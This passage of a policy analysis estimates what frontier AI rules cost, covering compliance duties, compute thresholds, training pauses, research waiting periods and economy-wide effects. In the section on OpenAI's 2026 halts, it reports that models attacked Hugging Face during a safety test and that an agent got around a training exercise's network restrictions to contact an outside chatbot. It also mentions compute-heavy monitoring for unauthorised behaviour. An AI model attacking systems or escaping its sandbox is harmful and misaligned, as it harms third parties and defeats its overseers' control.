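Rinehart concludes that officials may be systematically underestimating compliance costs, but the evidence is thin. The language models had no accounts or timesheets to work from, and their estimates differed more from one another than some did from the official figure. For the Commerce Department's survey, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, so two of the three were close to the official 333. The agreement about later years is more interesting, because California's economist assumed that a task shrinks to 15 to 30 percent of its first-year cost, which could easily be too optimistic. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the models' answers as a gut check.

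The California figures are most useful for showing how disagreements multiply. The state's economists considered scenarios in which a quarter, half or all of 52,326 businesses would have to comply, at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour. Rinehart points out that many small firms would hire consultants, at about $148. Taking the lowest and then the highest value of everything gives, for the first year:

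13,082 businesses × 120 hours × $56.40 = $89 million

52,326 businesses × 580 hours × $148 = $4.5 billion

No single input differs by as much as a factor of five, but the results differ by a factor of 50.

Rinehart's ten-year totals for California and the post's other scenarios are about ten times what their inputs produce, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. California's averaged figures are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which add up to between $490 million and $770 million over ten years before discounting. Rinehart gives a discounted value of $4 billion to $7 billion.

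Even the corrected totals are a poor guide to the cost of a compute threshold, because California's privacy rule covers tens of thousands of ordinary businesses, while a threshold at the frontier covers a handful of developers. The total for the threshold would be smaller even if the cost per company were a hundred times higher.

### The burden on smaller developers

A fixed cost is a larger share of spending for developers that spend less. Suppose the duties above a threshold cost $2 million per model, a round number somewhat above The Future Society's highest total. All inputs here are illustrative.

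| Cost of the training run | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | 20% |
| $100 million | $2 million | 2% |
| $1 billion | $2 million | 0.2% |

If training cost is proportional to compute, these are runs of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP at the 2023 price of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. Computation has since become cheaper, so the fixed cost of compliance is a larger share of the cost of a run at any given threshold. At half the 2023 price, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $5 million and the compliance share would be 40 percent. At the frontier, the share has fallen because developers have increased their spending. According to WIRED, a competitive model now takes billions of dollars of capital, and a compliance cost of $2 million is 0.1 percent of $2 billion.

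Besides the final training run, a developer has to pay for experiments, salaries and the computing power that serves its users, so the cost of the duties is always a smaller share of its whole budget than the share shown in the table.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, has made the small-developer objection most prominently. In October 2026 he attacked a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation, Sacks said that leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the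 expense more easily than their smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

On compute alone, the arithmetic supports him, because a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would reach developers for whom $2 million is a fifth of the training cost or more. Evidence from another field also suggests that regulatory costs can drive small products off the market. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave it, and reduced the value that users got from apps by about a third. That law, however, applied to app makers of almost every size.

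The reply to Sacks is that a threshold need not depend on compute alone. Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, duties apply only if a developer makes models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested a revenue figure of $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025).

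The spending and revenue tests cap the cost relative to a company's size. At $2 million per model, the cost is at most 0.2 percent of the research budget of a company that qualifies through research spending, and at most 0.4 percent of the revenue of one that qualifies through revenue. A start-up that trains a model of 10^25 FLOP for $10 million and has few customers pays nothing. If the bill in Congress contains the same tests as the published framework, Sacks's objection does not hold for the companies he is most concerned about.

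He did write "eventually", though. Anthropic's representative told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the threshold, and WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones arguably could. Such a company would hardly be small by then, and the $2 million would not ruin it. Heavier duties might matter more. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's November proposals include independent evaluators who work inside the company with access like that of employees, which would cost much more than a one-off evaluation.

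Legislators have to choose the money test carefully. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that under such a test, a well-funded laboratory with no sales could train frontier models without taking on any duties. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by applying transparency and incident-reporting duties to every developer above its compute line, whatever their revenue. Audits and other expensive duties begin only at higher levels of revenue and spending, and the top tier contains roughly five companies. Small developers above the line therefore still face a version of Sacks's problem, but only for the cheapest duties.

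In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing the duties on a developer's total spending on research or compute, with less weight on the properties of any one model. Fixed costs would then fall only on companies that can afford them. This approach is also attractive because developers increasingly improve their models by using compute after the main training run, which a count of training FLOP can miss.

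### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

The number of models above the threshold, the first term in the formula, is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. There were about 30 when they wrote in April 2025. For 10^26 FLOP, they forecast 45 to 148 models, up from two.

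They began with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023. The result depends heavily on the largest model's share of a year's training compute. If one model takes half, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes a twentieth, up to 20 can.

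At $2 million per model, the forecast implies a cumulative cost of $206 million to $612 million for models above 10^25 FLOP, before subtracting any baseline. An estimate based on the 30 models of April 2025 would have been $60 million, a large error even if the cost per model were exactly right.

Kumar and Manning warn that the number of regulated models could differ from their figures. The EU would not regulate a model that a Chinese company offers only in China, and some developers may avoid releasing a model where the rules would cover it. Image and video generators might not count as general-purpose models. But the rules could cover companies that modify someone else's model, and the forecast leaves those out. The database behind the forecast contains only notable models, so the medians are more likely too low than too high.

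Regulators could stop the number of covered models from growing by tying the threshold to the frontier. If a rule covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change up to 2028. At $2 million per model, that would cost about $30 million a year. But a model dangerous enough to regulate one year would fall outside the rule a year or two later without having become any safer.

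### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

California debated these costs when it considered Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered versions of those models that another developer had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. A fixed cost of $2 million would have added at most 2 percent to the cost of training a covered model, and up to 20 percent to the cost of fine-tuning one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill's duties also applied to auditors and to companies that supply computing power.

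The best-known warnings against California's SB 1047 were about economic effects beyond the cost of paperwork. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that it would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argued that liability for what other people did with a model would discourage small companies and open releases. Nobody can calculate these effects by multiplying hours by wages, because they depend on how courts would have read the law and where people would have chosen to work.

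Legislators softened the bill that same month, dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for false statements, among other changes. Anthropic, which had criticised the earlier text, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway. He argued in part that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence while smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous, which was nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

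Senator Scott Wiener followed SB 1047 with Senate Bill 53, which he expanded in July 2025 into a disclosure bill for the largest developers, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and gave up provisions on safety and liability. It became law in September 2025. Spending under SB 53 cannot show whether the warnings about SB 1047 were right, because SB 53 lacks the provisions that provoked the loudest warnings.

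The cost of SB 53 is also hard to forecast. Under the law, companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach in detail. Companies therefore largely choose how many tests to run on each model. One developer may run a year-long programme of evaluations while another writes a thin framework, and whatever each spends counts as its cost of compliance.

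Measuring what developers actually spend is harder still. SB 53 requires them to publish their safety frameworks, but not what they spent preparing them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models disclose even less to the public. They give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, so anything companies have spent on it so far is preparation. An analyst with access to company accounts would still have to separate spending on the three sets of rules, which overlap. CSIS finds that RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 and the EU code set deadlines that depend on the incident's severity. A developer with a team that can meet the shortest deadline can use it for all three, and a forecast that adds up separate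 estimates for each set of rules would count the cost of that team three times.

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, RAISE and the similar law in Illinois. That offers some indirect evidence that the company did not expect ruinous costs. But Anthropic is one of the largest developers, so its support is weak evidence about the cost to a smaller one.

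Any cost figures that emerge from SB 53 will soon be out of date. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom released recommendations in November 2026 for the state to set the safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The costs of similar open-ended audits have risen in the past.

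### What developers already do

The largest developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that it and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, were already documenting their adversarial testing and explaining their decisions to release models. Cost estimates for a law that requires this work should include it in the baseline.

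Suppose an established developer already spends $1.7 million per model on work that satisfies a $2 million duty. The law costs it an extra $300,000, or 0.03 percent of a $1 billion training run. A newcomer with no framework pays the whole $2 million, or 20 percent of a $10 million run. Relative to the size of its run, the newcomer's cost is nearly 670 times the established developer's. The ratio would be 100 if the established developer's existing spending were counted as a cost of the law. Voluntary frameworks thus reduce a rule's total cost to the industry but make the relative burden on developers less even. This is a better argument for Sacks's position than the one about FLOP, and another reason to include a revenue or spending test.

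However, voluntary spending is an unreliable baseline. A company can abandon its commitments when a competitor pulls ahead, and a law that prevents this costs the company whatever it would have saved. In that case, the law's benefit is also larger. Some companies may also have written their frameworks because they expected legislation, so part of the "voluntary" cost would be due to the law. Subtracting the cost of everything developers do today therefore understates the added cost.

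Legal duties can also require work that differs from what developers think is useful. Amodei writes that laws passed in 2023 and 2024 would have run a high risk of creating "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missing the real dangers, because nobody yet knew how best to test for those dangers. A developer that keeps its own tests and adds the prescribed ones saves nothing by already having a framework. Amodei thinks the dangers are now clear enough to justify mandatory third-party testing.

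### Whether AI will do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, argue that the cost per model will fall because AI systems will do much of the compliance work. Developers already use models to search other models for weaknesses. Future systems could also run safety evaluations, watch for incidents, draft transparency reports, track changes in the law and write to regulators. Paul Ohm, a law professor they discuss, expects the cost of compliance to fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of it to remain.

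The paper's main proposal is an "automatability trigger". Legislators would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once AI tools could do the compliance work for less than a set cost. This would especially protect small developers, who struggle to pay for compliance staff.

The Future Society's breakdown gives a rough idea of what automation could save. If automation removed 90 percent of the cost of internal tests and documentation but none of the cost of external evaluation, the total for a 10^24 model would fall by 79 percent, from €820,000 to about €170,000. The total for a 10^26 model would fall by only 64 percent, because external evaluation makes up a larger share of it. The savings would be proportionally larger for small developers, which would ease the problem that Sacks describes.

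Some of the work is hard to automate. O'Keefe and Frazier note that an AI agent cannot guard a data centre, and that some methods of training models to behave safely need a great deal of human judgement. People also want external evaluation because they do not fully trust the developer or its models. A developer's own AI system can prepare the evidence, but if it also judges the evidence, the evaluation is no longer independent. Automated tests also use computing power, and regulators may ask for more testing if it becomes cheaper.

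A rule triggered by the arrival of AI systems that can plan, run and document a serious safety evaluation could take effect after the first dangerous models appear, because those systems are close to the kind that the evaluations are for. Developers would also hold much of the evidence about whether the tools were good enough, and those who wanted to postpone the rule would have a reason to say that they were not. Automation also does not shorten the weeks that a finished model waits for an evaluator's decision, and for a company with a billion dollars' worth of chips, those weeks can cost far more than the evaluation.

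## The cost of pausing or delaying a training run

Pausing a training run leaves chips idle, delays the product, and gives rivals time to gain ground. Compliance adds little to the cost because a pause involves little paperwork. The three losses can differ in size by a factor of 100, so forecasters should estimate them separately. Only the loss from idle chips can be calculated from public prices.

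### Idle equipment

Suppose a developer has bought 100,000 chips for a training run at $35,000 each and writes them off over four years. The simplest estimate of the loss is:

idle loss = (chips × price ÷ service life in days) × days of delay × share left idle

The chips cost $3.5 billion and lose about $2.4 million of value a day. If all of them stand idle for six weeks, the developer loses about $100 million. If it moves 80 percent of them to serving customers or to other research, the loss falls to about $20 million.

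The lower figure assumes that the moved chips are as useful in other work as they would have been in training. That is optimistic, since the developer would have preferred to train. If the other work is worth three-quarters as much, the loss rises by $20 million.

Depreciation may also be the wrong measure of a pause's cost. It spreads the purchase cost evenly over four years, but a developer gives up whatever the chips could have earned during the pause. If similar chips rent for $2 an hour each (an illustrative price), 100,000 of them could earn $4.8 million a day, twice the depreciation.

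| What happens to the chips for six weeks | Loss by depreciation | Loss at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All stand idle | $100 million | $200 million |
| 80% move to equally valuable work | $20 million | $40 million |
| 80% move to work worth three-quarters as much | $40 million | $80 million |

The largest developers rent far more computing power than this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is about $100 million a day, as much as the 100,000 chips in the example lose in value in six weeks. The payment also covers electricity, buildings and the supplier's profit, and Anthropic would still use some of the capacity during a pause. But if a tenth of it stood idle for six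 weeks, Anthropic would pay about $430 million for the unused capacity.

Contracts like this make it hard to save money by pausing. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $252 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic would owe this money with or without a pause, so a forecaster should count the value of the work the rented chips don't do as the cost of pausing, not the rent.

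How much other work a developer can continue during a pause depends on the reason for the pause. A developer that is waiting for an evaluator's decision about one model can use its chips for almost anything else. If it pauses because its research systems are insecure, much of its other research has to stop too, and chips in an isolated research cluster may be hard to switch to publicly available services.

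### Later revenue and a lost lead

The cost of releasing a model late depends mainly on whether the developer loses sales or only postpones them. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month for six months, until something better replaces it. If a six-week delay moves that whole period back, the developer still earns the $6 billion, and at 8 percent interest the wait costs it about $55 million. If a rival's next model ends the period on the original date, the developer loses six weeks of sales, or about $1.4 billion, which is 25 times as much.

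Anthropic's revenue suggests that models have short commercial lives. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the last quarter before its October prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-week delay would cost the company less than six weeks of that revenue, because most customers would keep paying for the previous model. The company would lose only the extra amount that they and new customers would have spent on the better one.

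Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper estimate of the revenue lost to a six-week delay. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the second. At that rate, revenue grows by about 18 percent in six weeks. If all of this growth came six weeks late, revenue would be about 16 percent lower at any given time, or $2.6 billion less in a quarter the size of the third. A late model would delay only part of the growth, however, because some of it comes from new customers for existing models. The loss of profit would be smaller still because the company would also spend less on serving customers.

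An earlier delay shows how hard it is to check such estimates afterwards. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, quotes an October post by Amodei about the company's decision to withhold its Mythos model from February to June. He wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the delay coincided with revenue growth of 145 percent in the second quarter, much faster than in the third. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but nobody outside the company can tell because the earlier launch did not happen.

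The lost lead is even harder to put a price on. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail proprietary ones by about four months, and six weeks is about a third of that gap.

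Estimating the cost of those weeks requires guessing how many customers would leave and for how long. Yeni Şafak notes that none of the paid services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept market leadership for long. This could mean that customers switch easily and a late developer would lose them at once, or that it could win them back with its next model. Sales that go to a rival during the delay are already counted as lost revenue, so only losses that continue after the delayed model is released should count as the cost of the lost lead.

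As with Nvidia's lost sales to Huawei, most of this loss is a gain for a competitor. A company that pauses alone can lose ground to everyone, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggested in August. But if a rule delays every American developer equally, they lose ground only to developers outside the rule.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September

Two leading developers paused parts of their training in 2026, which gives some evidence beyond hypothetical chips. OpenAI acted after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July. It first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also halted reinforcement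 learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards its successes.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, while the company ran smaller training runs to test its safeguards. It said the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The effect on sales would come later. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

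The one useful number in OpenAI's statement is its estimate that automated monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model rather than training it. OpenAI now uses these monitoring systems to watch its most capable models for unauthorised behaviour. The 20 percent is relative to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing. If monitored inference took up 30 percent of a developer's chips, monitoring would need another 6 percent. For a developer with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips, or about $52 million a year in depreciation at the prices used above.

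This cost lasts as long as the monitoring, so within a few months it exceeds the $20 million lost in a six-week pause with most of the chips redeployed. A rule that allowed large training runs only with such monitoring could therefore cost more than a short delay. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, so applying the 20 percent figure to another company requires checking what that company would have to monitor.

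The second halt was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent got around the network restrictions of a training exercise and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time* reported that the security improvements made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

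ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid interface for software developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so OpenAI did not lose its current sales. But it decided to abandon the run in which the incident happened and start a new one with more safety training. A developer that pauses a run can save the half-trained model and continue later. If it abandons the run, it also loses the computing already done, which the usual calculation leaves out. Twenty days of computing on 100,000 chips would be worth $48 million, measured by the chips' depreciation, or nearly half the cost of leaving them idle for six weeks.

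### Anthropic's delay, in the prospectus and in the essay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He said the company would wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by January.

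Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued during the delay. It also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Their salaries are not an added cost of the delay, because Anthropic would have paid them anyway, but the company loses the work they would have done on new capabilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the small-scale research would make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

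Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had postponed the pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, and the dates are consistent with that.

In the prospectus, Anthropic said it paused training to protect the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and other intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In the essay, Amodei also cited better alignment, meaning work to make the model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accepted no such limits. Amodei presented the same sacrifice to the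 public as evidence of good faith. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes his claim that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

These statements do not contradict each other, and neither gives an amount. The legal risk of misleading investors makes it likely that Anthropic really did postpone something, but it is little help in estimating how much the delay cost. Companies can also be sued for leaving a risk out, so they list many things that might go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that long lists of risks are common in such filings. A warning that pauses "could" reduce revenue is therefore not a forecast that this pause would reduce revenue by much.

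The documents also differ on whether Anthropic would slow down alone. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as committing the company to admit outside evaluators, but otherwise to pace its work only if the whole industry did. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed its own delay and begun a trial in which it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, with an exemption for safety and security work. The wait is a small concession, but it goes beyond what Mowshowitz found in the prospectus.

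Amodei's critics doubt that outsiders can learn much from Anthropic's pause. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so it had new products to sell throughout. Yicai reported a similar suspicion about OpenAI in August, when some readers wondered whether laboratories might use safety to explain training runs that were going badly. If a run would have been late anyway, the pause cost little or nothing, and only the company that announced it knows when the run would otherwise have started.

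### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45. The rise is not good evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing or even benefit it. Economists do estimate the cost of regulations from share prices, but the method requires an event that is news, happens on its own, and has an effect large enough to distinguish from ordinary price movements. The delay met none of these conditions.

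Before the shares began trading on 19 November, the prospectus had disclosed a delay, so the price should already have reflected most of its cost. On the day of the essay, the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, which pushes up the price. Tech Trenches, which has no sympathy for Anthropic, acknowledges that it cannot tell how much of the rise the essay caused.

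Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, partly for security. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. Any investors who bought Anthropic's shares because of Amodei's passage about software were not reacting to the pause.

The last problem is that even a delay costing several billion dollars would be too small to detect among the daily movements in the share price. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. A loss of $2.6 billion, the upper estimate for one quarter's revenue, would be worth about 14 cents a share. The price rose by $14.57 that day. It had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $123.20 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

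### Pauses that the firms chose

Every pause described so far was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop, when to stop it and when they had done enough to resume. A company will normally pause only if it expects to gain more than it loses, whether by protecting its models from theft, avoiding another embarrassing incident or improving its reputation. A voluntary pause shows that the company considered the cost bearable under those conditions, but not what a pause would cost a company that had to stop at the worst moment.

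A voluntary pause probably idles less equipment and delays less revenue than a compulsory pause of the same length, because the developer chooses when it starts and what it covers. The developer can pause just after releasing a new model, when its chips are in demand for serving customers, and can keep its most valuable experiments running. A legal deadline may fall when a run is two-thirds finished and a rival is about to release a product. The law may also define the forbidden work more broadly than an engineer would.

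When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026, they risked falling behind competitors that kept training. A law covering all of them would largely prevent this. A forecaster using those pauses to predict the cost of a law should therefore lower the estimate for losses to domestic competitors, but raise the estimates for idle equipment and late revenue. Nobody has published the figures needed to say by how much.

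Voluntary pauses also affect how much delay a later law adds. If Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait and Congress then requires 60 days, the law adds 46 days for Anthropic and 60 for a competitor without such a policy. As with voluntary safety testing, though, Anthropic might have dropped its wait without the law, in which case the law adds 60 days for Anthropic too.

### A waiting period before using new models for research

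Amodei wants Congress to require a developer that has built a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Mynavi News describes the aim as preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. The wait itself would not stop the developer from selling the new model or continuing its research with the old one.

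The chips keep working during the wait of 60 to 90 days, so the developer loses only the extra speed its researchers would have gained from the new model. A forecast that counted all 100,000 chips as idle for that time would wrongly put the loss at $144 million to $216 million.

Suppose researchers with the new model can do in 10 days what takes 12 days with the old one. After a 60-day wait, the developer is 10 days behind where it would have been, and after a 90-day wait it is 15 days behind. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the developer would be 30 days behind after the shorter wait and 45 after the longer one. The delay would approach the full length of the wait only if the new model made research many times faster.

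METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides a rough check on these assumptions. It estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. Anthropic released several models in that period, so each one must have contributed much less than a doubling on average. The assumption of a 20 percent gain is therefore reasonable for now, and implies that a developer would lose days or weeks of progress per generation by waiting.

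The cost of a pause would rise as AI systems took over more of the research. This is deliberate, because the danger the rule addresses would rise at the same time. A forecast based on today's models would therefore soon be too low, and companies would have more and more reason to argue for shorter waits.

### Moving computing from research to customers

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing progress without leaving chips idle. A developer would record how it uses its computing power, publish the breakdown about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. In their example, which uses illustrative figures, the developer at first uses 66 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, including the share of customers' usage that feeds back into training. Under the limit, that share falls to 20 percent, and the share for serving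 customers rises to 51 percent.

The direct loss from idle equipment would then be close to zero if customers wanted the extra capacity. In the example, customers had received 19 percent of the computing, or 21 percent with the part that feeds into training, so the developer would have to find uses for about two and a half times as much and would probably have to cut prices. Yeni Şafak reports that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 percent between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026. It quotes Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, who expects that even another 90 percent cut would not shrink total spending as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace.

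If Khan is right, the developer could sell much of the extra capacity without losing revenue, and its customers would get far more computing for their money. Any estimate of the limit's cost to society should include that gain, though a developer would probably leave it out of its own forecast. If demand is weaker, some chips will sit idle or do work of little value, as in the table above.

The larger effect is slower research. Cutting research's share of computing from 66 to 20 percent leaves it with 30 percent of its original computing. Because the limit applies to the share, the amount can still grow as total computing grows. If total AI computing grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, as Kumar and Manning assumed, research would regain its earlier amount after about ten months. Progress would remain slower than without the limit, though better algorithms would offset part of the loss.

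A developer could not calculate the cost by multiplying those ten months by its monthly revenue, because it would still have products to sell and more computing available to run them, and the same limit would also have slowed its rivals. The main uncertainty is the value of the models that would otherwise have arrived earlier. Neither chip prices nor any of the 2026 pauses provides a good estimate of that value.

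### Whether a limit protects the leaders

Smaller developers and their supporters object that a freeze would keep the current leaders ahead, because those companies already have capable models, customers and money, while a challenger needs to train a better model to get them. Tech Trenches makes an objection similar to Sacks's, that a company that has just completed an $81 billion share offering can bear the costs of Amodei's proposals more easily than a laboratory still trying to reach the frontier.

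Cash reserves differ greatly between AI companies. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has $100 million in the bank would use up 30 percent of its money in a 90-day halt, with no income from the model it was waiting to train. A delay could determine whether such a company survives, and multiplying daily depreciation by the length of the delay would not account for that risk.

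But the objection applies more to a freeze on all runs above a fixed size than to Amodei's waiting period. A freeze does lock in the leaders' advantage if they have already exceeded that size. The waiting period is for companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up further behind could use the time to catch up. The rule would apply to the start-up only once it became a serious competitor, and the leaders would then have the same obligation.

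A limit on the share of computing used for research could be especially hard on a young laboratory. An established developer can shift chips from research to serving its millions of customers, but a laboratory that has not released a product may use nearly all its computing for research. Under a 20 percent limit, it would have to rent out most of its chips or leave them idle. Dean and Larsen describe in an appendix how a limit could apply only to frontier companies, which would avoid much of this problem. As with the duties that apply above a compute threshold, the effect on small developers depends more on which companies are covered than on the average cost.

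### Estimates for the whole economy

Forecasts of the cost to the economy are much larger than any developer's losses because they start with investment in AI, now an important part of American growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. Without those categories, which include more than AI, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent.

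A limit on AI could wipe out nearly all growth only if the workers, electricity and savings that went into data centres would otherwise have stood unused. Furman suggested instead that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere might very roughly have replaced half of what AI contributed.

Ignoring imports can also overstate the loss to the domestic economy. Many of the chips in American data centres come from abroad, and national accounts subtract imports from domestic output. Suppose AI investment equals 2 percent of the economy and a strict limit cuts it by a quarter. The headline loss is 0.5 percent of output. If half of the cancelled spending would have gone on imports, the domestic loss is 0.25 percent. If half of the idle workers and capital then move to other uses, the loss falls to 0.125 percent, a quarter of the headline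 figure.

Redeployment takes time. An electrician can move from a data centre to a factory within weeks, but a half-finished data centre or a specialised chip cannot be converted to another use. A cost estimate that assumes no redeployment may therefore be about right for the first months of a sudden limit and far too high for later years. It would stay about right for longer in a recession, when other employers are not hiring.

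A sudden fall in AI investment could also do damage through debt. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected, with falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. The sums are large enough to take this seriously, with Anthropic alone reporting contractual obligations of $895.4 billion in its amended prospectus, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). A six-week delay would not cancel these contracts, so estimating its cost from a collapse in investment would be misleading. A permanent limit could cause such a collapse if it convinced lenders that the data centres would never pay for themselves.

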